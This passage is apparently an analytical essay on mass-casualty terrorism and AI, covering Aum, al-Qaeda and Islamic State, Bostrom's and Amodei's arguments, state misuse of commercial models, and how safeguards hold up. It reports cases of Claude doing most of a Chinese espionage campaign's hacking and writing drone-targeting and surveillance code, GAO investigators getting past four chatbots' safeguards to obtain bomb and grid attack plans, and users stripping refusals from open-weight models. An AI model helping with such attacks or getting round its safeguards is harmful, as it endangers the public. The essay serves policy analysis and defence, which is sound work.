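That reading is plausible but hard to disprove, since it treats the lack of attacks as evidence of ambition. In a passage reproduced in Never Yet Melted's *Former WMD Chief's Report* (2010), Mowatt-Larssen also offers a simpler explanation, which is that the response to the September 2001 attacks may have disrupted the programmes. Either way, al-Qaeda is hard to reconcile with the view that groups with a political cause don't want these weapons. Its supporters lived mostly in Muslim countries and its chosen targets were in the West, so a nuclear bomb in an American city would have killed few of them before any retaliation.

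Islamic State had a better chance than Aum or al-Qaeda, because from 2014 it governed a large part of Iraq and Syria. When it took Mosul that June, it occupied the city's university and took over its resources, according to UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated its crimes in Iraq. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that UNITAD found the group had developed at least eight chemical agents, tested them on people and carried out at least 13 attacks. Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Iraq* cites a higher count from the analysts IHS Jane's, who had concluded by November 2016 that the group had used chemical weapons at least 19 times.

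UNITAD identified more than 3,000 victims of these attacks, including survivors, the American Society of International Law noted in 2021. UNITAD's preliminary findings also covered the testing of biological agents, according to the Arms Control Association.

Holding territory did not stop Islamic State from using poison in the country it meant to rule. Territory may have made restraint less likely, because it gave the group laboratories, staff and prisoners to experiment on. The group kept to weapons whose effects it could confine to a place, which fits Byman and Subrahmanian's point about constituents. But it would also have done so if it had been unable to make weapons that spread further, and the published findings don't show which explanation is right.

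### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if mass killing became easy. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could have banned the ingredients or kept the secret for long. Cities would then have survived only if nobody wanted to destroy them, but a large enough population always includes someone who does.

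Bostrom uses the term "the apocalyptic residual" for actors who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. Their motives might be ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. The argument does not depend on explaining these motives. If each randomly chosen person has some small chance of being willing to act this way, then by the law of large numbers, a population of billions almost certainly contains many who are.

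The danger from groups that want mass killing depends on how hard the available weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Suppose five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one small nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive that, though a group like Aum or al-Qaeda would become much more threatening. If the same five people could instead make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom judges that Aum and al-Qaeda would both likely have used nuclear or biological weapons if they had obtained them.

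One response is to reduce the number of people willing to carry out mass killing. Bostrom expects little from this, estimating that halving their number would cut the risk of civilisational devastation from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. The estimate rests on uncertainty about how many attackers it would take, which might be one or many thousands. Bostrom treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one. That range is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten. If the uncertainty covers six factors of ten, the chance that the required number falls in that range is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 percent. If it covers three, the chance is 10 percent.

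The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more hopeful. In a reply to Bostrom, he proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation, which he calls a modest proposal. They disagree less than it seems, because Bostrom's estimate concerns the end of civilisation. For attacks that each kill thousands, half as many willing attackers should mean roughly half as many attacks, so deradicalisation would be well worth funding.

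### Ability and motive

Few people have both the desire and the skill to kill on this scale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this has been no coincidence. He builds on Bill Joy's fear of empowered "extreme individuals" and suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable personality, a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the discipline to learn how.

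Amodei worries that AI will break this link by giving the loner the biologist's ability. He describes the danger as coming more from patient help over weeks or months, like technical support for someone who doesn't understand computers, than from facts, many of which are already public.

A little algebra makes the claim more exact. Let *m* be the chance that a given person attempts such an attack in a given year, and *s* the chance that this person's attempt would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is the population multiplied by the average of *m* × *s*, and

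average(*m* × *s*) = average(*m*) × average(*s*) + covariance(*m*, *s*).

If the people most likely to try are the least likely to succeed, the covariance is negative and lowers the total. If AI gave everyone the same high *s*, the average would rise and the covariance would become zero, so society would lose two protections at once. But AI may help experts more than beginners, in which case everyone would become more dangerous but some of the negative covariance would remain.

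Amodei supports the correlation with examples rather than measurements. He cites Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs for nearly two decades, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. He argues that such cases are famous because they are so unusual. Studies finding that many terrorists are fairly well educated seem to contradict him. He replies that if successful attacks require skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even when most people with the motive are not. That reasoning is sound, but it means that a list of successful attackers can't show whether the correlation holds. Researchers would also need to include people who tried and failed, and people who wanted to try and gave up.

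Aum is a harder case for the argument than Amodei allows. He treats it as a rare skilled organisation, and wrongly calls Endo its leader in a footnote. Its scientists included a chemist who made its sarin and a physicist who had graduated top of his class, and people like these had careers to lose. They joined what looked like a spiritual movement, and the group later gave them the motive for mass killing. A stable personality at 25 was little protection against several years of Asahara's influence.

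Amodei says the best objection to his view is that people who could use AI models for mass killing might not want to. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at only the people he hates, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of careful work, even with an AI explaining each step, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience.

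Amodei grants that the world may get lucky in this way but calls that "very flimsy protection to rely on", because a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". Motives change, sometimes for no visible reason. He notes that the style of mass murder seems to follow fashion, with serial killers common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, though no new technology explains the shift. Ideological terrorists can also be patient, as the September 2001 hijackers were.

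The point about fashion is the strongest part of the reply, and it matches Bostrom's expectation that more people would consider a method after one attack had made it famous. It also helps explain why past behaviour is a poor guide, since nobody has yet carried out such an attack for others to copy. The claim that the motive need appear only once is weaker, because it holds only if the first person who tries is likely to succeed. If one attempt in a hundred works, the motive has to appear about a hundred times.

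Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years, which depends on numbers he does not give.

### How many attempts a year

An invented example shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose that one billion people use AI models capable of helping with a mass-casualty attack, that one in 100 million of them intends such an attack, and that one in ten of those people tries in any given year. Then

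1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 attempt a year.

If 1 percent of attempts succeed, the world suffers one such attack a century on average, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years is about 10 percent. If 10 percent succeed, the average rises to one a decade and the ten-year chance to nearly two in three.

Intent has the widest range of any input. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. Using one in a million in the example gives 100 attempts a year and, with 1 percent success, one attack every year. The two figures for intent differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because they describe different situations. Many more people might do something terrible if it took an afternoon than if it took a year, so intent can't be treated as fixed when the work gets easier.

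The share who try each year is just as uncertain. Aum's persistence suggests a high figure for organised groups, and Amodei's objection suggests a low one for individuals. The example also assumes that new people replace those who die or go to prison, and that attempts are independent. If attackers copy one another, decades without an attempt could be followed by several in a few months.

Even the number of users is less certain than it seems, because it should include only people who can reach a model that would help them. That number depends on safeguards and on who can download the weights.

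In the three decades since Aum's attacks, no group or individual outside a government has killed thousands of people with a chemical or biological weapon. If such attacks happened at random once a decade on average, the chance of going three decades without one would be about 5%. At an average of once a century, it would be about 75%. The record is therefore evidence against the higher rate and easily consistent with the lower one, but it narrows the range of plausible rates only a little. It also comes almost entirely from years when would-be attackers could not ask an AI for help.

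## What states opposed to the West seek from AI

Governments that can already kill thousands of people with ordinary weapons want different things from AI than a would-be mass killer does. Their armies, spy services and police employ large staffs to watch, translate, plan and write, and AI can do much of that work faster. The states American officials call hostile are usually China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which differ widely in their resources and their reasons for wanting AI.

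On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, presented the American intelligence agencies' joint annual threat assessment to the Senate. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. She named no comparable goal for the other three states.

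Gabbard also described cooperation among the four as selective and mostly between pairs. Iran expected help from the others in two recent wars and got little or none. China would therefore not necessarily share an advance in AI with Iran, although Iran can download Chinese open-weight models like anyone else.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that AI is far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025, and that the agencies said almost nothing about AI-made disinformation. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's attention to the four states but objected to its hedging about current hacking operations and the most likely crisis over Taiwan. The public version omits the intelligence behind its judgements, so outsiders can't check them.

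Press reports of these judgements can also differ from what officials said. Gabbard mentioned an operation in August 2025 in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort health services and other organisations. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but Gabbard named no country in her published remarks.

### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises many of its purchases online through requests for proposals, which describe what it wants and invite companies to bid. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations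 against the Chinese.

Many PLA units wanted software that gathers information and recommends decisions. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, recognise submarines by their sound, or work out the orbits of satellites. Probasco and colleagues interpret these requests as an effort to counter American strengths at sea and in space. They also explain that the PLA considers its own officers a weakness and hopes software will compensate for it.

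Some of the PLA's requests concerned persuasion and control. One unit wanted a library of faces and voices, drawn from material in at least ten languages, for making fake videos. Another asked for portable equipment to make them in Tibet, so the PLA may be buying some of these tools to manage China's own population.

A request is good evidence that someone in the PLA wanted a product enough to budget for it, but it does not show that a company delivered the product, that it worked, or that any unit uses it. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The authors found no major weapons among them, and the collection contains no classified purchases. It therefore probably misses the most serious projects and includes many that led to nothing.

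The wording of some requests is also ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" can mean something to shoot at or simply an object for a camera to detect, so Probasco and colleagues warn that some requests about space may be harmless. They do not count requests by purpose, because many are vague or cover several purposes. Other researchers can't easily check their interpretations, because the requests are no longer online and the authors do not cite individual documents, which they consider sensitive.

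Contract awards are stronger evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. A separate CSET study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years identified 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 won more than one contract. This is consistent with a military trying many things on a small scale.

Among the 338 repeat winners CSET examined, state-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. But almost three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. These figures count contracts regardless of size, so they don't show who received most of the money. They do show that private firms have a regular route for bringing civilian AI into the armed forces.

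### DeepSeek in uniform

Chinese military buyers name DeepSeek's open-weight models more often than any other civilian AI. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on these models. The procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of what the PLA buys.

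Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen tenders from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2025 pointed to DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. In February 2025, the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents, and patents often describe products that are never made.

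Some of these claims deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short to assess anything in depth. The researchers are therefore comparing a fast, shallow calculation with a kind of planning that nobody does. Reuters could not verify the result.

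Later documents are more specific about what PLA units want. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick quote an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted a hacker training ground with "intelligent attack" functions. McFaul and Bresnick say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA adapts what those laboratories release. It also seeks advanced American chips despite export controls.

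Some Chinese weapons researchers have used American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in China who drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages with Claude for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked that user to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. It banned both users, but the second was already running a private model alongside Claude.

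Western armed forces pursue the same applications. Probasco and colleagues compare the software the PLA wants with America's Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. The Pentagon planned to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, partly to offset China's larger numbers. The PLA's requests are evidence of what it thinks modern armed forces need, but they are much weaker evidence of whether China intends to start a war.

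### Doubts among Chinese military writers

Chinese officers and defence scientists disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Its supporters include researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, who estimate that its design cuts training energy by about 40 percent compared with GPT-4-class systems. They also like that smaller versions could run on drones, which may lose contact with headquarters when an enemy jams their signals.

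Cheung and Lau found sceptics in the same literature. Experts at the PLA's academy for artillery and air defence warn that DeepSeek's R1 model is too big for small autonomous machines. The smaller V3 fits better but reasons less deeply, and it sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence institutes complain of delays that vary unpredictably, results that they can't reproduce when the network is under strain, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

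Other writers fear that an enemy could study or manipulate a system if some of its parts are public. They also worry that officers will be unable to explain a decision to kill if nobody can follow the steps a model took to reach it. Supporters of wide deployment propose several layers of checks in response.

Most of these sceptics want the PLA to test AI tools properly before relying on them, rather than give up on AI. Many American officers say the same about their own military. The Chinese Communist Party insists on strict control of the armed forces, which gives it another reason to dislike weapons that behave unpredictably. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, but this is weak evidence of what engineers will build.

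### Russia

Russia's main use for AI is the war in Ukraine. American intelligence agencies were already concerned in their 2025 assessment about Russia's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, according to Defense One. Much of the demand comes from jamming. Pilots need a radio link to steer their drones, and both armies work hard to jam it. A drone that can recognise its target with its own camera can complete the attack after losing the link. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was using an attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine is also developing autonomous drones to overcome jamming.

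According to Anthropic's September report, a small team in Russia began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team designed an onboard model to select targets, including people, and to order detonation without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any swarm flew in combat.

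Anthropic judged that the developers were freelancers who mixed civilian and military work, rather than a state body. They claimed to have money from the Defence Ministry and other Russian state sources, which Anthropic could not confirm. The case is therefore better evidence of what skilled Russians can attempt with a commercial model than of what the Russian army has. Russia has no company training models near the frontier, but it hardly needs one for this purpose, because a model small enough to fit on a drone can recognise a vehicle from the air.

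Russia also uses AI for propaganda. Anthropic removed an account in the Central African Republic that produced daily material for a local radio station in coordination with Russian state media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention, but the radio station already had listeners, so the operation needed AI only to write the scripts.

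### Iran

Iran's government was much weaker by 2026. Gabbard told the Senate in March that American-led strikes had largely degraded the regime, which had killed thousands of people while suppressing protests earlier in the year. The government's documented uses of AI reflect its conflicts with both foreign enemies and its own citizens.

Anthropic found that a user linked to Iran had used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region. The user drew on public sources such as satellite imagery, photographs and ship identifiers, so Claude mainly saved the labour of finding and arranging the information. That can still matter in a war where ships move every day. Anthropic banned the account and passed what it knew to governments. Its report does not connect the handbooks with any attack.

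The surveillance is better documented. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 posts on Twitter (now X) and named 39 opposition accounts. Both units built tools that fed a shared system of files on individuals. Claude refused open requests to profile people but did much of the programming for the tools.

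Three state-aligned propaganda bodies in Iran also used Claude to plan campaigns at home and abroad, although Anthropic blocks access from the country. They apparently thought an American chatbot was worth the trouble even when cheaper or less restricted models were available. They may have found it better at programming, or they may have used every model they could get. Anthropic can't see what they do with other companies' models.

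Armed groups close to Iran are also interested in AI for weapons. Anthropic describes a team in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The team test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed. The Houthi movement, which Iran supports, controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic does not say which group the team belonged to.

### North Korea

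North Korea needs money and gets some of it through hacking. According to Gabbard, its hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helps pay for the country's weapons programmes. AI makes it easier for the hackers to deceive foreigners in their own language.

One North Korean scheme is to get workers hired for remote jobs under false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used the company's models to prepare fraudulent applications for software and other remote jobs. Their behaviour matched known North Korean schemes, though OpenAI could not determine where the users were. Security Affairs' *Google* reports that UNC2970, a hacking group linked to North Korea, used Google's Gemini model to gather information about its targets. State-backed groups also use language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into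 giving up passwords. The models help them avoid the clumsy grammar that used to give these messages away.

It is hard to say how much AI helped North Korea steal the $2 billion, because its hackers were already very good at this. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, they took about $600 million from the payment network of a single online game.

The evidence on North Korea's military use of AI is weaker. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI. North Korea has reason to exaggerate such a test to frighten its neighbours, and outsiders can't inspect the drones. But it sent more than 11,000 soldiers to fight for Russia in 2024, and Gabbard said they had gained experience of modern warfare and new equipment. They may have learned more there about useful battlefield AI than they could have from North Korean laboratories.

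### State hackers and commercial models

The most widely discussed case of a state using a commercial model became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

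The hackers built a system that divided the work among several copies of Claude. Claude searched for weak points, broke into networks, and sorted stolen data by its possible value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from examining a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its supervisor spent two to ten minutes.

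Claude also made basic mistakes. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check all of its output. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the model of that time.

AI clearly increased the number of targets a few people could attack at once. It did most of the work, but it may not have given the well-funded Chinese group an ability it lacked. The group used mostly standard, freely available hacking tools, and might have broken into the same organisations with more people and more time.

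By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In one new case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its activity is consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the software kit for a drone's vision system. When security products detected its malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it.

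In another case, it is unclear whether the attackers worked for a state. A Chinese-speaking group, probably in the city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and surveyed the networks of foreign governments. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for jobs at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. But the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence service. Its members may have been contractors, or students hoping to become contractors.

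All of the hacking cases in that report involved Anthropic's weaker model families. The company found no malicious hacking with its strongest, Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. State hackers can therefore do a good deal with AI well behind the frontier.

Google has seen a similar change. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. The 11 May edition described "industrial-scale" use of AI. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* lists China, North Korea and Russia as the countries linked to the growing activity. But according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a blog post from the Google team, a criminal rather than a state was the first to exploit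 a previously unknown software flaw with an attack that Google believes AI helped to develop.

OpenAI's recent reports deal more with persuasion and repression. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned of a much wider set of covert operations because the same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on them. Such actors may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

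OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for using its models to influence American debates about AI. OpenAI has a large stake in those debates, so it benefits if the public associates one side with Beijing. The accounts may well have been Chinese, but many Americans held the same opinions on their own.

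These companies know more than anyone else about how hackers use their models, but they also have products to sell, and their reports advertise both how capable the models are and how closely the companies watch them. Each company sees only its own service, and a disciplined state agency would do its most sensitive work on a private copy of an open-weight model. The published cases may therefore overrepresent people who were careless, or who thought a better model was worth the risk of discovery.

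### Military adoption, parity and superintelligence

When people say that a hostile state "wants AI", they may mean that its armed forces want to use existing AI, that its government wants to equal or overtake the United States in AI, or that it is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The strength of the evidence varies widely between these aims.

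The evidence is strongest for military adoption. China's purchases, Russia's drones and Iran's surveillance tools suggest that their agencies want practical help soon, which doesn't require the best model. DeepSeek's models suited PLA buyers partly because they were cheap and could run on Chinese chips. A pause in training would affect only later models, so existing ones would remain available, including the chatbots that Boko Haram used.

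Of the four states, only China could realistically aim to match or overtake the United States in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American agencies wrote in their 2025 assessment, quoted by Dawn, that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to become the most influential AI power by 2030. They also wrote that the PLA planned to use language models for fake news and hacking.

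Influence and leadership in AI could mean several things. The 2026 assessment stresses how widely China is spreading AI through its economy and abroad, according to Defense One. A country could lead in factories, exports and daily use even if its best model is some months behind America's. The PLA's interest in finding submarines suggests another kind of parity, in which China cancels particular American advantages without matching the United States everywhere.

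Public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence is weak. The purchases reported by CSET and Jamestown are for translation, targeting, surveillance and planning, often with delivery in a few months. Cheung and Lau describe the state as focused on applying AI and spreading its use. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working toward superintelligence. American companies say similar things, and such statements alone are not proof of government policy.

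A state could be seeking superintelligence even though procurement notices do not mention it, because nobody would order it through a public tender. More likely signs of a secret programme would be the government taking control of the chips that private laboratories use, moving their leading researchers into closed institutes, or stopping companies from publishing the weights of their best models. Some of these steps could also have ordinary explanations, such as a shortage of chips or a wish to protect trade secrets. Russia, Iran and North Korea lack the computing power to compete in developing superintelligence, whatever their leaders might want.

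## How hostile actors obtain advanced AI

Training a frontier model from scratch is the hardest way to obtain advanced AI, and few organisations can attempt it. A government or armed group without that ability can instead open an account with a developer, download a model whose weights are public, train its own model on another model's answers, or steal a model's weights.

### Hosted models

Using a hosted model takes an internet connection, an account and sometimes a monthly fee. The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed had used ordinary commercial chatbots. Other extremists split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers quoted in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Blocking a country does not reliably keep its government out. Iranian state propagandists used Claude even though Anthropic blocks access from Iran.

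Developers have more control over this route than over any other. Two tests in 2026 examined how well models' safeguards work.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, put almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 leading models and announced the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026). About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway, so counting opening refusals would overstate their safety. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but a much smaller share of requests about some other weapons.

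The overall figure doesn't describe hosted models very well, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. That breakdown comes from *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) by Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark. Third parties had already removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving those two out would lower the overall figure to a little over a quarter, if every model received the same number of requests and nearly everything the two supplied was usable.

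The two safest models were Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. So whether a model's weights were public did not determine how well it refused before anyone retrained it. But anyone can retrain a private copy of Falcon3, while only Anthropic can retrain Claude.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested only hosted models. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. All four produced feasible attack plans in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans involved bombs and two the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in every case, sometimes by suspending an account, but the investigators got past them.

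ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators checked the attack plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. All four AI companies told the investigators they had since improved their models and safeguards.

### What the safeguard tests leave out

GAO tested each of the four platforms once, which is enough to show that a determined person can get a plan, but not how often attempts succeed. Even if each attempt had only a 47 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in twenty.

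Both tests also assess only the information in a model's answers. Hadley measures uplift by comparing a model's answer with what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time. Nobody in either test had to get materials, stay calm or avoid the police. The investigators were also professionals, who may be better than a frightened teenager at judging which parts of an answer are wrong.

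The information in the four plans was not new, according to GAO, but the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. The time saved could matter more to someone who would have given up quickly than to a patient attacker, who might have assembled the information anyway. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that more attacks will probably involve AI, but he doubted that it would make attacks more numerous or more successful.

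The benchmark allowed only one question and one answer. This could understate the risk, because a real user can keep asking, or overstate it, because a company that can see the whole conversation may notice something a single question would not reveal. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, one chatbot refused a request because of the pattern in the user's earlier questions, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

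Neither test shows whether a company would have called the police, or whether the police would have acted in time. DW reports that British Columbia planned to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a mass school shooting there in February 2026. If the province is right, OpenAI had a warning that it would not have had if the shooter had used a private model, but it did not act on that warning by reporting it.

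### Open-weight models

A person who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account to use it, but does need hardware to run it. Small models run on a laptop, but the best ones do not. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, they would take up 3 terabytes of memory, which is about 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A government can buy or rent that many chips, and a rich armed group could too, but few individuals can.

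Hadley calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property. Someone in a country with lax rules could remove a large model's safeguards, run it in a data centre and sell access. A lone attacker would then need only an account, and the operator would have no interest in refusing harmful requests.

How much a hostile actor gives up by using an open-weight model depends on how far the model trails the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a common index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

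These figures compare downloadable models with those on sale, and the leading companies may have stronger unreleased models. An attacker who depends on downloads is usually further behind than the launch-day figure, because the gap grows every day until someone publishes a better downloadable model.

Most other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and raised it to four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

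Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train their models for the public tests, or the training data may have included the answers. If so, the usual rankings make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

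The best estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In October 2026, it scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

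The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for older open-weight models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

A four-month lag helps defenders if they use the time to repair software or prepare for new kinds of attack. It doesn't help much if last year's models could already do what the attacker needs.

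### Why safeguards fail after release, and what Moonshot tried

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, and its developer has no way to stop them. According to Hadley, researchers have done this to Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and altered copies of other models circulate on the same websites as the originals. Removing refusals can also damage a model, and public evidence is lacking on how well the newest and largest models resist such removal. Hadley knows of no major developer that has published its own test.

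The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. Hadley recounts that British and American government evaluators tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot published the weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5.

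Moonshot tried to make the next version of the model itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out much of what a hacker needs to know without being trained on hacking material.

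Someone with a model's weights could try to teach it the material left out of its training, but that is harder than removing its refusals. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and British government researchers found that models trained without certain dangerous biological texts resisted long attempts to teach them the subject. Leaving material out may work better for specialised biology, which a model can't easily infer from other subjects, than for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

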